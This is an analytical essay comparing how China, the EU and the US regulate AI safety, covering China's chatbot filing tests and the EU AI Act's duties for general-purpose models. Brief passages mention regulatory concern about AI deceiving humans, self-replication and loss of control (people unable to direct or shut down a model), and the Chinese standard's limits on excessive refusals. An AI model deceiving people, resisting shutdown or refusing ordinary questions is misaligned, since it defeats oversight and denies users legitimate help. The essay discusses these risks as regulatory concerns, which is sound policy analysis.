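# How Legal Traditions in China, the European Union and the United States Shape What Counts as AI Safety

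## Legal traditions, the meanings of safety and how laws are compared

Since 2022, governments in China, the European Union and the United States have regulated the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in different ways. The EU adopted one long statute, the AI Act, in 2024. Chinese ministries issue separate measures for separate technologies, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and, since 2023, generative AI services. In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the spring of 2026, so rules came from state legislatures, courts and presidents instead.

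The word "safety", or a translation of it, appears in all three bodies of rules, but it does not always cover the same harms. Chinese rules treat a chatbot's criticism of the ruling party as a safety problem, while US rules do not. The EU's AI Act covers software that ranks job applicants unfairly, even if nobody is physically harmed. Legal scholars often attribute these differences to legal tradition, while others point to politics, the shape of the local industry or rivalry between states. The cause matters to a developer that hopes to train one model for all three markets, because a difference that comes from an election may disappear at the next one, while one that comes from long legal habit probably will not.

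### Three legal traditions

*The Civil Law Tradition*, a standard introduction by John Henry Merryman and Rogelio Pérez-Perdomo, distinguishes legal systems from legal traditions. A legal system is a working set of institutions, procedures and rules, so the United States alone has fifty-one, one federal and fifty state. A legal tradition is a set of long-held, "historically conditioned attitudes" to what law is, its role in society, and how people should make, apply and teach it. For AI rules, the useful features are those an outsider can observe: who makes the rules, who enforces them, what courts do, and whose interests come first when interests collide. Some writers prefer the term "legal culture". According to the *Legal Culture* entry in the Max Planck encyclopedia of European private law, they sometimes use it as a synonym for legal tradition and sometimes to mean a society's values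 and attitudes toward its law.

The two most influential legal traditions are civil law, which descends from Roman law and centers on codes, and common law, which began in medieval England and developed through judges' decisions.

The European Union sits mostly on the civil law side. According to Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo, people trained in civil law wrote its basic charters and have run its legal institutions since, although Ireland, a member state, is a common law country. EU law also has an established method for regulating dangerous products. Legislators write general safety requirements into a statute, private standards bodies turn these into technical specifications, and the manufacturer shows before sale that its product meets them. The AI Act extends this last step, called conformity assessment, to AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. The EU's Charter of Fundamental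 Rights has been binding since 2009, and the AI Act accordingly protects rights such as privacy and non-discrimination as well as health and safety. The product-safety method therefore has to cover harms it was not designed for, such as a hiring system discriminating between job applicants.

In American common law, judges reason from earlier decisions, and much of the law on injuries comes from those decisions rather than from a code. Someone harmed by a product can sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and a jury of ordinary citizens often decides whether the maker took reasonable care and how much it owes. Under federalism, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all pass laws. The First Amendment limits what any of them can do about speech, so a statute that dictated which political opinions a chatbot may express would face a serious challenge in court. Some American law also applies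 before any harm occurs. Federal agencies approve medicines and aircraft designs before anyone can sell them, but general-purpose AI models had no such regime when the three governments began to write AI rules.

China imported codes from civil law countries around the turn of the twentieth century. Zhuang (2006), in *Legal Transplantation in the People's Republic of China*, argues that the modern Chinese legal system rests on foreign law rather than traditional Chinese law, and lists "civil code", "natural person" and "public law" among the imported terms. Earlier editions of Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo's book more cautiously treated socialist law, including China's, as a third tradition, and they note that comparative lawyers also recognise a distinct East Asian tradition. Today the National People's Congress passes broad statutes and ministries supply the detail, often jointly. According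 to Sun (2026), in *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, seven departments issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The constitution and the Legislation Law both provide for the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, and a company that objects to an AI rule has little prospect of getting a judge to set it aside.

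### Safety, security and alignment

Chinese AI rules use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually refers to accidents, and "security" to deliberate attack or to threats against the state. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had to choose between them when it translated a draft national standard for generative AI services. The Chinese drafters' own English title uses "security". In a note to CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the translators say they still chose "safety" in most places because the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

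That choice is defensible, because the draft is labelled "Cybersecurity Technology" and takes its definitions from a glossary of information-security terms. But neither "security" nor "safety" covers both a malfunction and a harm to the state. CSET itself describes the standard's main purpose as stopping AI systems from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A chatbot that produces such criticism has malfunctioned, in the sense that its provider did not want the output, and in the regulator's view it has also harmed the state.

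Still, vocabulary alone explains little. German, one of the languages in which the AI Act is law, has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models may follow to show that they comply with the Act, deals with "safety and security" together. The Chinese usage is distinctive because of what officials have included in the word's meaning, above all the stability of the political order.

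The English phrase "AI safety law" causes a different confusion because it combines three things that can vary separately: safety, alignment and regulation. AI safety, the broadest, means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether the cause is a defect, a malicious user or a loss of control, in which a system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Alignment is narrower, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a normative problem, specifying how a system should act, and a technical problem, getting the system to comply. A well-aligned system can be unsafe, since a model that faithfully follows instructions will also follow a fraudster's, while a badly aligned one may do no harm if it is weak or well contained. Regulation places duties on the people and organisations that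 build, sell and use AI, and changes a model's behaviour only through them.

Statutes therefore affect a chatbot's answers indirectly. Legislators bind a company, the company writes specifications for its model, and engineers train the model to follow them, using ratings from people and from other AI systems. Kolt and colleagues complain that most current techniques train models to follow company policies or satisfy individual users, with little public input. They propose "legal alignment", in which developers would design systems to comply with the law directly, much as a person does. They acknowledge that when a model has users in several countries, the relevant law could be that of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Their argument also relies on the legitimacy of law in democracies, where lawmakers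 answer to the public. It is therefore hard to apply to China, and a developer who accepted it would still have to decide what to do about Chinese rules on political content.

### How lawyers compare laws

Comparative law, the study of legal systems side by side, has no agreed method. Mark Van Hoecke argues in *Methodology of Comparative Legal Research* that researchers need a "toolbox" of methods rather than a single one.

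The best-known tool is functional comparison, made popular by Zweigert and Kötz's textbook *Introduction to Comparative Law*. Zweigert went further than most in 1971, calling functionality the "basic methodological principle of all comparative law." According to the Max Planck encyclopedia's entry on *Comparative Law*, his premise was that law exists to respond to social problems and that all societies face essentially the same ones. The comparatist describes a problem factually, without using any country's legal terms, then compares how each system responds and what results. Suppose a faulty heater burns down a house. One country may have a code article on defective goods, another may leave the matter to a jury, and in a third an inspector may order a recall. These arrangements are comparable despite their different legal labels because each responds to the same problem.

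In *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, Michaels (2006) distinguishes seven concepts of functionalism across academic disciplines and argues that comparative lawyers use all of them, largely without noticing that they conflict. He considers functional equivalence the most robust concept. Under it, any institutions, legal or not, are comparable if they serve similar functions. This usefully widens a comparison of AI rules beyond legislation, since a company's usage policy or an insurer's conditions may do in one country what a statute does in another. Michaels judges the functional method strong for understanding and comparing laws, but weak for deciding which law is better or for unifying them.

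The method's premise that legal systems face the same problems causes more trouble for comparing AI laws than its untidiness does. China, the EU and the United States may all have to deal with a chatbot that spreads a false accusation, but only China treats a chatbot that questions one-party rule as a problem. A researcher who sets out to compare laws on "harmful political output" has therefore already adopted one government's definition of harm.

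The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that societies mostly copy laws from one another rather than devise their own. One of his examples is a set of rules on the property of married couples, which passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian Peninsula, from Spain to California and from California to other western states. On this view, much law operates in a society very unlike the one that produced it, so law and society must be less closely connected than most scholars suppose. Zhuang's account of China's imported legal concepts is consistent with this view. If Watson is right, a ministry in Beijing could copy a European rule on risk assessment, or European lawmakers could copy a Chinese one, without first importing the surrounding culture.

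Pierre Legrand replied that only the words of a rule can move between legal systems. In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), he treats a rule as a form of words together with the meaning that a legal community gives it. That meaning depends on the interpreters' schooling, language and expectations, which differ from place to place, often without the interpreters being aware of it. When another community adopts the words, its interpreters give them a new meaning, so the rule becomes a different one. On this view, a foreign reader would learn very little from a phrase such as "the public interest" in an AI law until she knew who interprets it and whom that interpreter answers to.

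Watson protested that Legrand had caricatured him. He said he had never supposed that a borrowed rule works exactly as it did in its country of origin. Even within one country, he noted, a ban on cocaine means one thing to a small dealer and another to a police officer. He argued that identical rules make two legal systems much more alike than they would otherwise be. Foljanty (2015), in *Legal Transfers as Processes of Cultural Translation*, calls both positions quite extreme. In her reading, Legrand never denied that legislators use foreign law as a model, and he and Watson really disagreed about what law is.

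Gunther Teubner objected to the transplant metaphor because it suggests that a legal system must either accept or reject a foreign rule. His test case in *Legal Irritants* (1998) is a 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which brought the continental concept of good faith into British law. British judges had resisted the concept, and in 1992 the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Teubner expected good faith to act as an irritant in British law. Lawyers would have to rework it in their own terms, and parts of the existing law would change in the process. He attributed much of this to economics, because British and continental firms operate under different "production regimes", his term for the ways in which economies organise production, and these make different demands on contract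 law. He therefore expected attempts to unify European law to create new differences.

Teubner also objected to Legrand that if every rule reflects a whole culture, it is hard to say anything specific about how a particular rule will change, or to explain why so many legal transfers have gone quickly and smoothly. The same objection applies to much writing on AI and culture.

### Five levels of comparison

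Watson's account suggests that vocabulary and lists of risks will spread quickly between AI laws. Legrand's and Teubner's accounts suggest that the shared vocabulary will take on different meanings once officials, judges and companies apply it. Comparing the texts alone cannot show which expectation is right, so a comparison also has to examine how the laws are applied. If, hypothetically, all three systems required chatbots to be "safe for children", the comparison would need to establish what each system treated as safe in practice.

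| Level | Question | What a comparison might find |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Do the rules use the same terms? | All three have "safe for children". |
| Risks | Do they list the same harms? | All three list sexual content; one adds political content, another adds manipulative selling. |
| Tests | How does a provider show that it has complied? | One system has set test questions before release, another a written risk assessment; in the third, nothing happens until a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. |
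| Enforcement | Who acts when something goes wrong, and how? | A regulator suspends the service, a regulator imposes a fine, or a jury awards damages. |
| Model behaviour | Do users get different answers? | A twelve-year-old who asks the same question gets the same careful reply everywhere. |

Agreement at one level is weak evidence of agreement at the next. Laws may use the same words for different tests, so studies that count terms in legal texts can measure only part of the overlap. Legal systems can also differ at one level and produce the same result at another, as in the last row. Enforcement may differ completely, but users will still get the same product if the company finds it cheaper to train a single cautious model than three local ones.

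### Tradition and its rivals

*Legal Cultures and Strategies for Implementing Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (Karpiuk-Wawryszuk and Kasprowicz, 2025) argues that legal tradition influences how AI is regulated. Building on Legrand, it suggests that common law systems, which work from precedent, may adapt more flexibly to AI, that continental systems may seek a comprehensive framework, and that such differences may affect how societies approach alignment. The AI Act fits this account well, but China fits it poorly because, although it also has codes, Sun characterises its AI policy as one of "small steps and targeted cuts". Some of the paper's American evidence also points to causes other than legal culture. The paper reports that Republicans opposed AI regulation because they feared losing the country's technological lead, which has more to do with party politics and foreign competition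 than with precedent.

Political interest is the most obvious rival explanation. Governments write rules that serve their supporters or keep them in power, and many of these rules can conveniently be labelled "safety". Industry structure is another explanation. Sun links the EU's recent attempts to simplify its rules to an economy of small firms and start-ups, for which compliance is expensive, and the US federal government's restraint to lobbying by Silicon Valley. Geopolitical rivalry also matters. The White House policy framework of March 2026 presents light regulation as a way to secure American dominance in AI. These causes overlap, and popular labels tend to blur them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the American regime as market-driven, the European as rights-oriented and the Chinese as state-led. Sun finds these labels useful but also cites Wenlong Li's objection that they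 hide conflicts within each regime and the gap between written rules and enforcement.

Explanations from tradition can also easily become circular. Nobody can observe an attitude toward law directly, so a scholar may infer the tradition from the rules and then cite the tradition as the cause of those rules. Scholars can partly guard against this by checking whether the rules changed sharply while the tradition stayed the same, in which case tradition alone cannot explain the change.

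In the United States, legal tradition seems a reasonable explanation for the form of the dispute over AI regulation, a contest between federal and state power that may well end in court, but a poor one for federal policy in any given year. President Biden signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and that December signed another directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Constitution, the jury system and the common law of tort did not change in that time, so the change of president better explains the shift in policy. The form of the dispute hardly changed, with both presidents acting by executive order while Congress passed no general AI statute and the states kept legislating. In 2025, before the December order, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium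 on state AI regulation.

The European case is more mixed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Europe's legal tradition had not changed since the Act was adopted the year before, and worry about competitiveness partly explains the proposal. Tradition also played a part, because the Act relies on private bodies to write the technical standards, and those bodies were unlikely to finish before late 2026.

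The test works in one direction only, because a rule that lasts a decade may reflect either a legal tradition or a government whose interests have not changed. In China especially, observers can seldom separate political interest from legal tradition, because one party has governed since 1949 and its leadership is part of the legal order.

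## China's tests for a chatbot before public release

China's rules for public chatbots changed substantially between April and July 2023, too quickly for legal tradition alone to explain. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, followed in July and took effect on 15 August. The Measures are short and general. The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025.

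### From a finished model to a filing number

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public (Article 2). A Shanghai start-up whose chatbot is used only by its staff is therefore exempt. Once the start-up opens the chatbot to the public, Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, but it concerns a service's influence on the public rather than the model's capability. A modest chatbot with many users is therefore more likely to need a filing than a very capable model used inside a factory.

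A company whose application calls someone else's filed model through an interface only has to register the application with the local internet office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on recent filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior substantive approval. Filing, by contrast, requires a self-assessment report and ends with an official number. The Shanghai start-up trained its own model, so it must file, probably twice. A generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central regulator and a separate generative AI filing with the provincial one, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by Yin, Deng and colleagues at the law firm Fangda Partners.

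In practice, according to Pi and colleagues, filing works as approval before market entry, and failure to complete it can prevent a launch. The word "filing" suggests only that the company notifies the regulator, and Article 17 does not specify that the filing must come before launch, although the April draft did. After launch, the company must display the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

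*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that 64 services completed the filing process in 2023 and 238 in 2024. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 446. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with a further 955 applications registered. The Administration's notices cover only completed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applicants fail or give up.

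### The company's own assessment

The start-up has to assess its own model before it files. GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how, and most of its numbers come from an earlier technical document, TC260-003, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English version of the final standard, and AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) is one of the earlier document.

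The assessment starts with training data. Before collecting from a source (a website domain, data supplier or open dataset), the company examines a random sample of its content. If more than 5 percent is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and discards any source that fails.

The 5 percent limit applies to each source, and the finished dataset must meet stricter limits. For each type of data, such as text or images, the company filters everything and then has people check at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. The company also runs keyword and classifier checks on at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of the data checked must pass. The standard allows foreign data if the company "reasonably" combines it with domestic data, but gives no ratio.

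The chatbot's answers have to avoid 31 risks, which the standard divides into five groups. The standard defines "illegal and unhealthy" data as data containing any of the first 29. The last two concern only the quality of answers in sensitive services. The company also has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with a minimum number for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
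|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
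| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them on the first two groups. The company can divide the other 870 as it likes.

Most of the list concerns harmful content, much of which would be equally objectionable if a person had written it. No entry mentions loss of control, or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. However, it included no test for these risks, and the final standard omits the clause. A separate policy document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, addresses some of these risks, but a company preparing a filing does not have to reach any score on them.

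### What the thresholds allow

To test the model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its question bank and has people check the responses. It also uses keywords and classifiers to check a sample of at least 1,000 answers. In both tests, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

At the minimum sample size of 1,000 answers, a model passes with 100 unsafe answers and fails with 101, so the result for a model near the limit depends partly on chance. If a model's true rate of safe answers is 91 percent and each answer is an independent draw, the expected number of unsafe answers is 90, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 9. This model will pass about 88 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 89 percent, which ought to fail, will pass about 17 percent of the time. The standard does not limit how often a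 company may repeat its own test, and in four independent attempts the weaker model would be more likely than not to pass at least once.

Luck matters less if the company has written only the minimum 2,000 questions, because the sample is then half the question bank. A model that answers 91 percent of those questions safely would pass about 95 percent of the time.

A larger weakness is that the 90 percent pass mark applies to all the risks combined. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25, give 75 other unsafe answers, and still pass. The standard sets no pass mark for individual risks, although a company or an official could easily calculate a score for each.

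The test questions are about the listed risks, and most people ask a chatbot about other things, so a 90 percent score does not mean that one in ten ordinary answers is unsafe. The standard also applies the 90 percent figure to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company that adds a filter between the model and the user may offer a considerably safer service than its score implies.

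A model could score well on this test by refusing all controversial questions, so the standard also limits refusals. It requires the model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. The company writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer, and draws a sample of at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second.

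The bank of questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore cannot comply by blocking every question that mentions an ethnic group. It has to train the model to distinguish an ordinary question from an extreme one on the same subject, which is much harder than matching keywords. The company also needs a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly.

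### The regulator's own test

The company writes the questions and judges the answers, so the reliability of its assessment depends on its honesty and effort. The predecessor document, in the AGORA text, let a company either assess itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed signatures from the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the assessment's legal part. The report could also list failures, if it explained them, and conclude that the company had "partially met" the requirements. The document did not specify whether a company that had only partially met them could complete its filing, which left the decision to officials.

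Officials also run tests of their own. The Financial Times described them in a July 2024 article, quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The Cyberspace Administration had required ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI, among others, to undergo a review in which officials put batches of questions, many of them political, to their models. An employee of a company in Hangzhou said that a special team came to the office and carried out the audit in a conference room. The company failed the first time, and the employee said the reason "wasn't very clear". Its staff consulted their peers, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

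This is one anonymous account from the system's first year, and the procedure may have become easier since. In February 2026, Beijing officials said at a press conference that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing alone had filed 216 models by then.

Companies can also hire agencies to coach their chatbots for the government's test. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes these agencies as a "cottage industry". It calls the test a 2,000-question exam, although the standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a sample of at least 1,000. Such coaching may raise a model's score on familiar types of question without making it much safer on unfamiliar ones.

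Scores depend heavily on who writes the questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1 percent. ByteDance's score is far below the standard's 90 percent, even though the same report describes the company as a leader in replacing problematic answers in real time. The laboratory used its own test, so its scores are not directly comparable with the standard's figure. Still, the gap suggests that a 90 percent pass rate means little to anyone who has not seen the questions, and the regulator does not publish the ones it uses.

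### A recommended standard with binding effect

The "T" in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes GB/T 45654-2025 as a recommended standard, while *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, lists it among the requirements that providers must satisfy. Each description is right in one sense. No article of the Measures mentions the standard, but the regulator decides on filings, and the standard's introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Its predecessor included an explicit instruction for providers to follow its assessment methods when they filed and to submit the resulting report.

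TC260-003 let a company use a different safety measure if it could prove that the measure worked equally well. The company would have had to persuade the same officials who were deciding whether it could launch. Few start-ups are likely to take that risk when they can follow the published numbers instead.

European product law also relies on technical standards, and companies help write standards in many countries. About forty organisations drafted China's GB/T 45654-2025, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which all had a direct interest in tests they could pass. The companies worked alongside universities and state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

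More distinctively, the rules leave much to officials' discretion. Officials decide what counts as influence on public opinion, a reasonable share of foreign data or an obviously extreme question, and the first group of risks includes a catch-all for any other content the law prohibits. The Measures set no deadline for a decision on a filing and provide no appeal against a refusal. A company that knows its exact pass rate may still not know whether it will be allowed to launch.

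Legal tradition explains part of this arrangement. Filing was common in Chinese administration long before AI, as Pi and colleagues point out, and the Cyberspace Administration had already built an algorithm registry for its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Officials adapted this familiar procedure for chatbots. Tradition explains less about how strict the procedure should be, and the government changed its position on that within three months.

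### The 2023 draft and the softer final rules

DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published the April 2023 text in English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The draft differs from the final Measures mainly in the following ways.

| Subject | April draft | July Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch | Services with influence on public opinion or the capacity to mobilise people |
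| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | "Effective measures" to increase these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Promptly stop and remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities |
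| Fine where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The final text also has a narrower scope than the draft. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covered the research and development of generative AI as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence is ambiguous and may have covered only development for public services, but a cautious company could not have relied on that reading. The final text explicitly exempts research, development and use that do not involve a public service.

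The draft required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate. A language model cannot guarantee true output, so almost every provider would have broken this rule. Singer and Sheehan call the requirement "effectively impossible" to meet. They report that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while technology companies lobbied quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released a limited version of Ernie Bot a month before the draft.

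The government also had economic reasons to listen. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, growth had dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, was the second of seven departments to sign the final Measures, after the Cyberspace Administration. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a sign of bureaucratic influence.

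This is good but not conclusive evidence of industrial policy, because governments often soften drafts after consultation and some of the changes only corrected technical mistakes. Still, most of the concessions reduced costs or legal risks for companies. One did so by removing a protection for users, a ban on profiling people from what they type. The final version kept the political prohibitions and added one on content that harms the nation's image. The interests of the planning ministry and the companies therefore seem to have influenced how much providers had to do, but not which political content the government would tolerate.

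Industrial policy has also influenced how local governments handle filing. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. A city that pays for completed filings, or competes for AI companies as Beijing does, has a reason to help applicants through the process.

### Enforcement after launch

CSET notes that the final standard is much more detailed than the earlier draft, for example on personal information and copyright in training data. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

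Under the rules on personal information, assessors take at least 4,000 random items from the entire training set, and the company passes only if every item that contains personal information has the consent of the person concerned or some other legal basis. A company that trained its model on billions of web pages could hardly prove this. The growth in filings suggests that assessors do not fail nearly everyone, so they probably accept a generous reading of "other legal basis".

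The continuing duties are also hard to enforce. A company must update its test questions monthly and reassess its model after every "important" upgrade, but it decides which upgrades are important and does the reassessment in-house. Before launch, however, the regulator can withhold the filing number. CSET's doubt is therefore more convincing about a company's internal work, before and after the filing, than about the filing itself.

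If a provider breaks the Measures, Article 21 requires regulators to apply the penalties in other laws first, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service. Article 19 requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

Few enforcement cases have been published. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicised ten, of which one concerned the safety assessment required for synthetic media services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). Officials more often report on content. They counted 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated material removed, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Magzter in December 2025.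 That figure shows active policing of what people post online, but not whether anyone checks that a chatbot that scored 90 percent before launch would still do so after a year of updates.

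## The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives the provider of a chatbot's underlying model a set of duties, some due before release and some after. The European Commission can investigate and fine a provider that neglects them. A company does not need a filing number or any other approval from a regulator to launch a chatbot in the EU.

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It treats AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and border control as "high-risk" and regulates it much as the EU regulates lifts or toys. Article 50 requires labels on some AI-generated content. Since August 2025 the Act has also covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of the most capable of these models have extra duties.

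### Product safety and fundamental rights

The Act's high-risk layer follows the EU's product-safety method most closely. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Technical standards fill in the details of these requirements. They are voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A standard is harmonised if the Commission requested it and then listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

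The company often carries out the conformity assessment itself and then puts the CE mark on its product. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, known as a notified body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This regulation, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. AI inside a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure. Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and take it off the market.

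Several of the rules protect fundamental rights. The company must check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and it may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if it cannot find the bias any other way. Public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems would affect people's rights before using them. National equality bodies can obtain a company's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

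Relying on standards works better for lift safety than for protecting rights. A standard for lifts can set the load a cable must bear. If hiring software shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, a standard can specify how to measure the gap. But discrimination law lets an employer justify some gaps of this kind, and a court has to judge the justification on the facts. A company could therefore follow the standard and still discriminate unlawfully.

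### The threshold of 10^25 operations

For general-purpose models, the Act keeps the general legal requirements and the self-assessment but drops the notified bodies and the CE mark. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale.

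Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the law also uses training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets a threshold ten times higher.

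The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer planning this model to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since a developer usually knows its compute budget in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

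The threshold is easy to apply but soon becomes outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the figure. The Commission can do so, but the figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

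### From safety framework to incident report

The Act states the extra duties in a few lines. A provider must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into ten commitments.

The developer first writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework includes a forecast of when the developer will have a model more dangerous than any it has built. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

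The developer then identifies the risks. Every signatory with a model in this category must assess four.

| Risk | What the signatory has to assess |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably |
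| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The developer must also consider a longer list that covers discrimination, privacy, public mental health, freedom of expression and "non-human welfare", but it decides which of these are systemic risks of its model.

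The four compulsory risks barely overlap with those in China's standard for chatbots. Discrimination is in both documents, but only the Chinese standard requires test questions on it. The closest match is between manipulation in the Code and harmful false information in the Chinese standard, but the two entries have different aims. The Code's entry is meant to protect democratic processes, while the Chinese entry falls under the heading "core socialist values".

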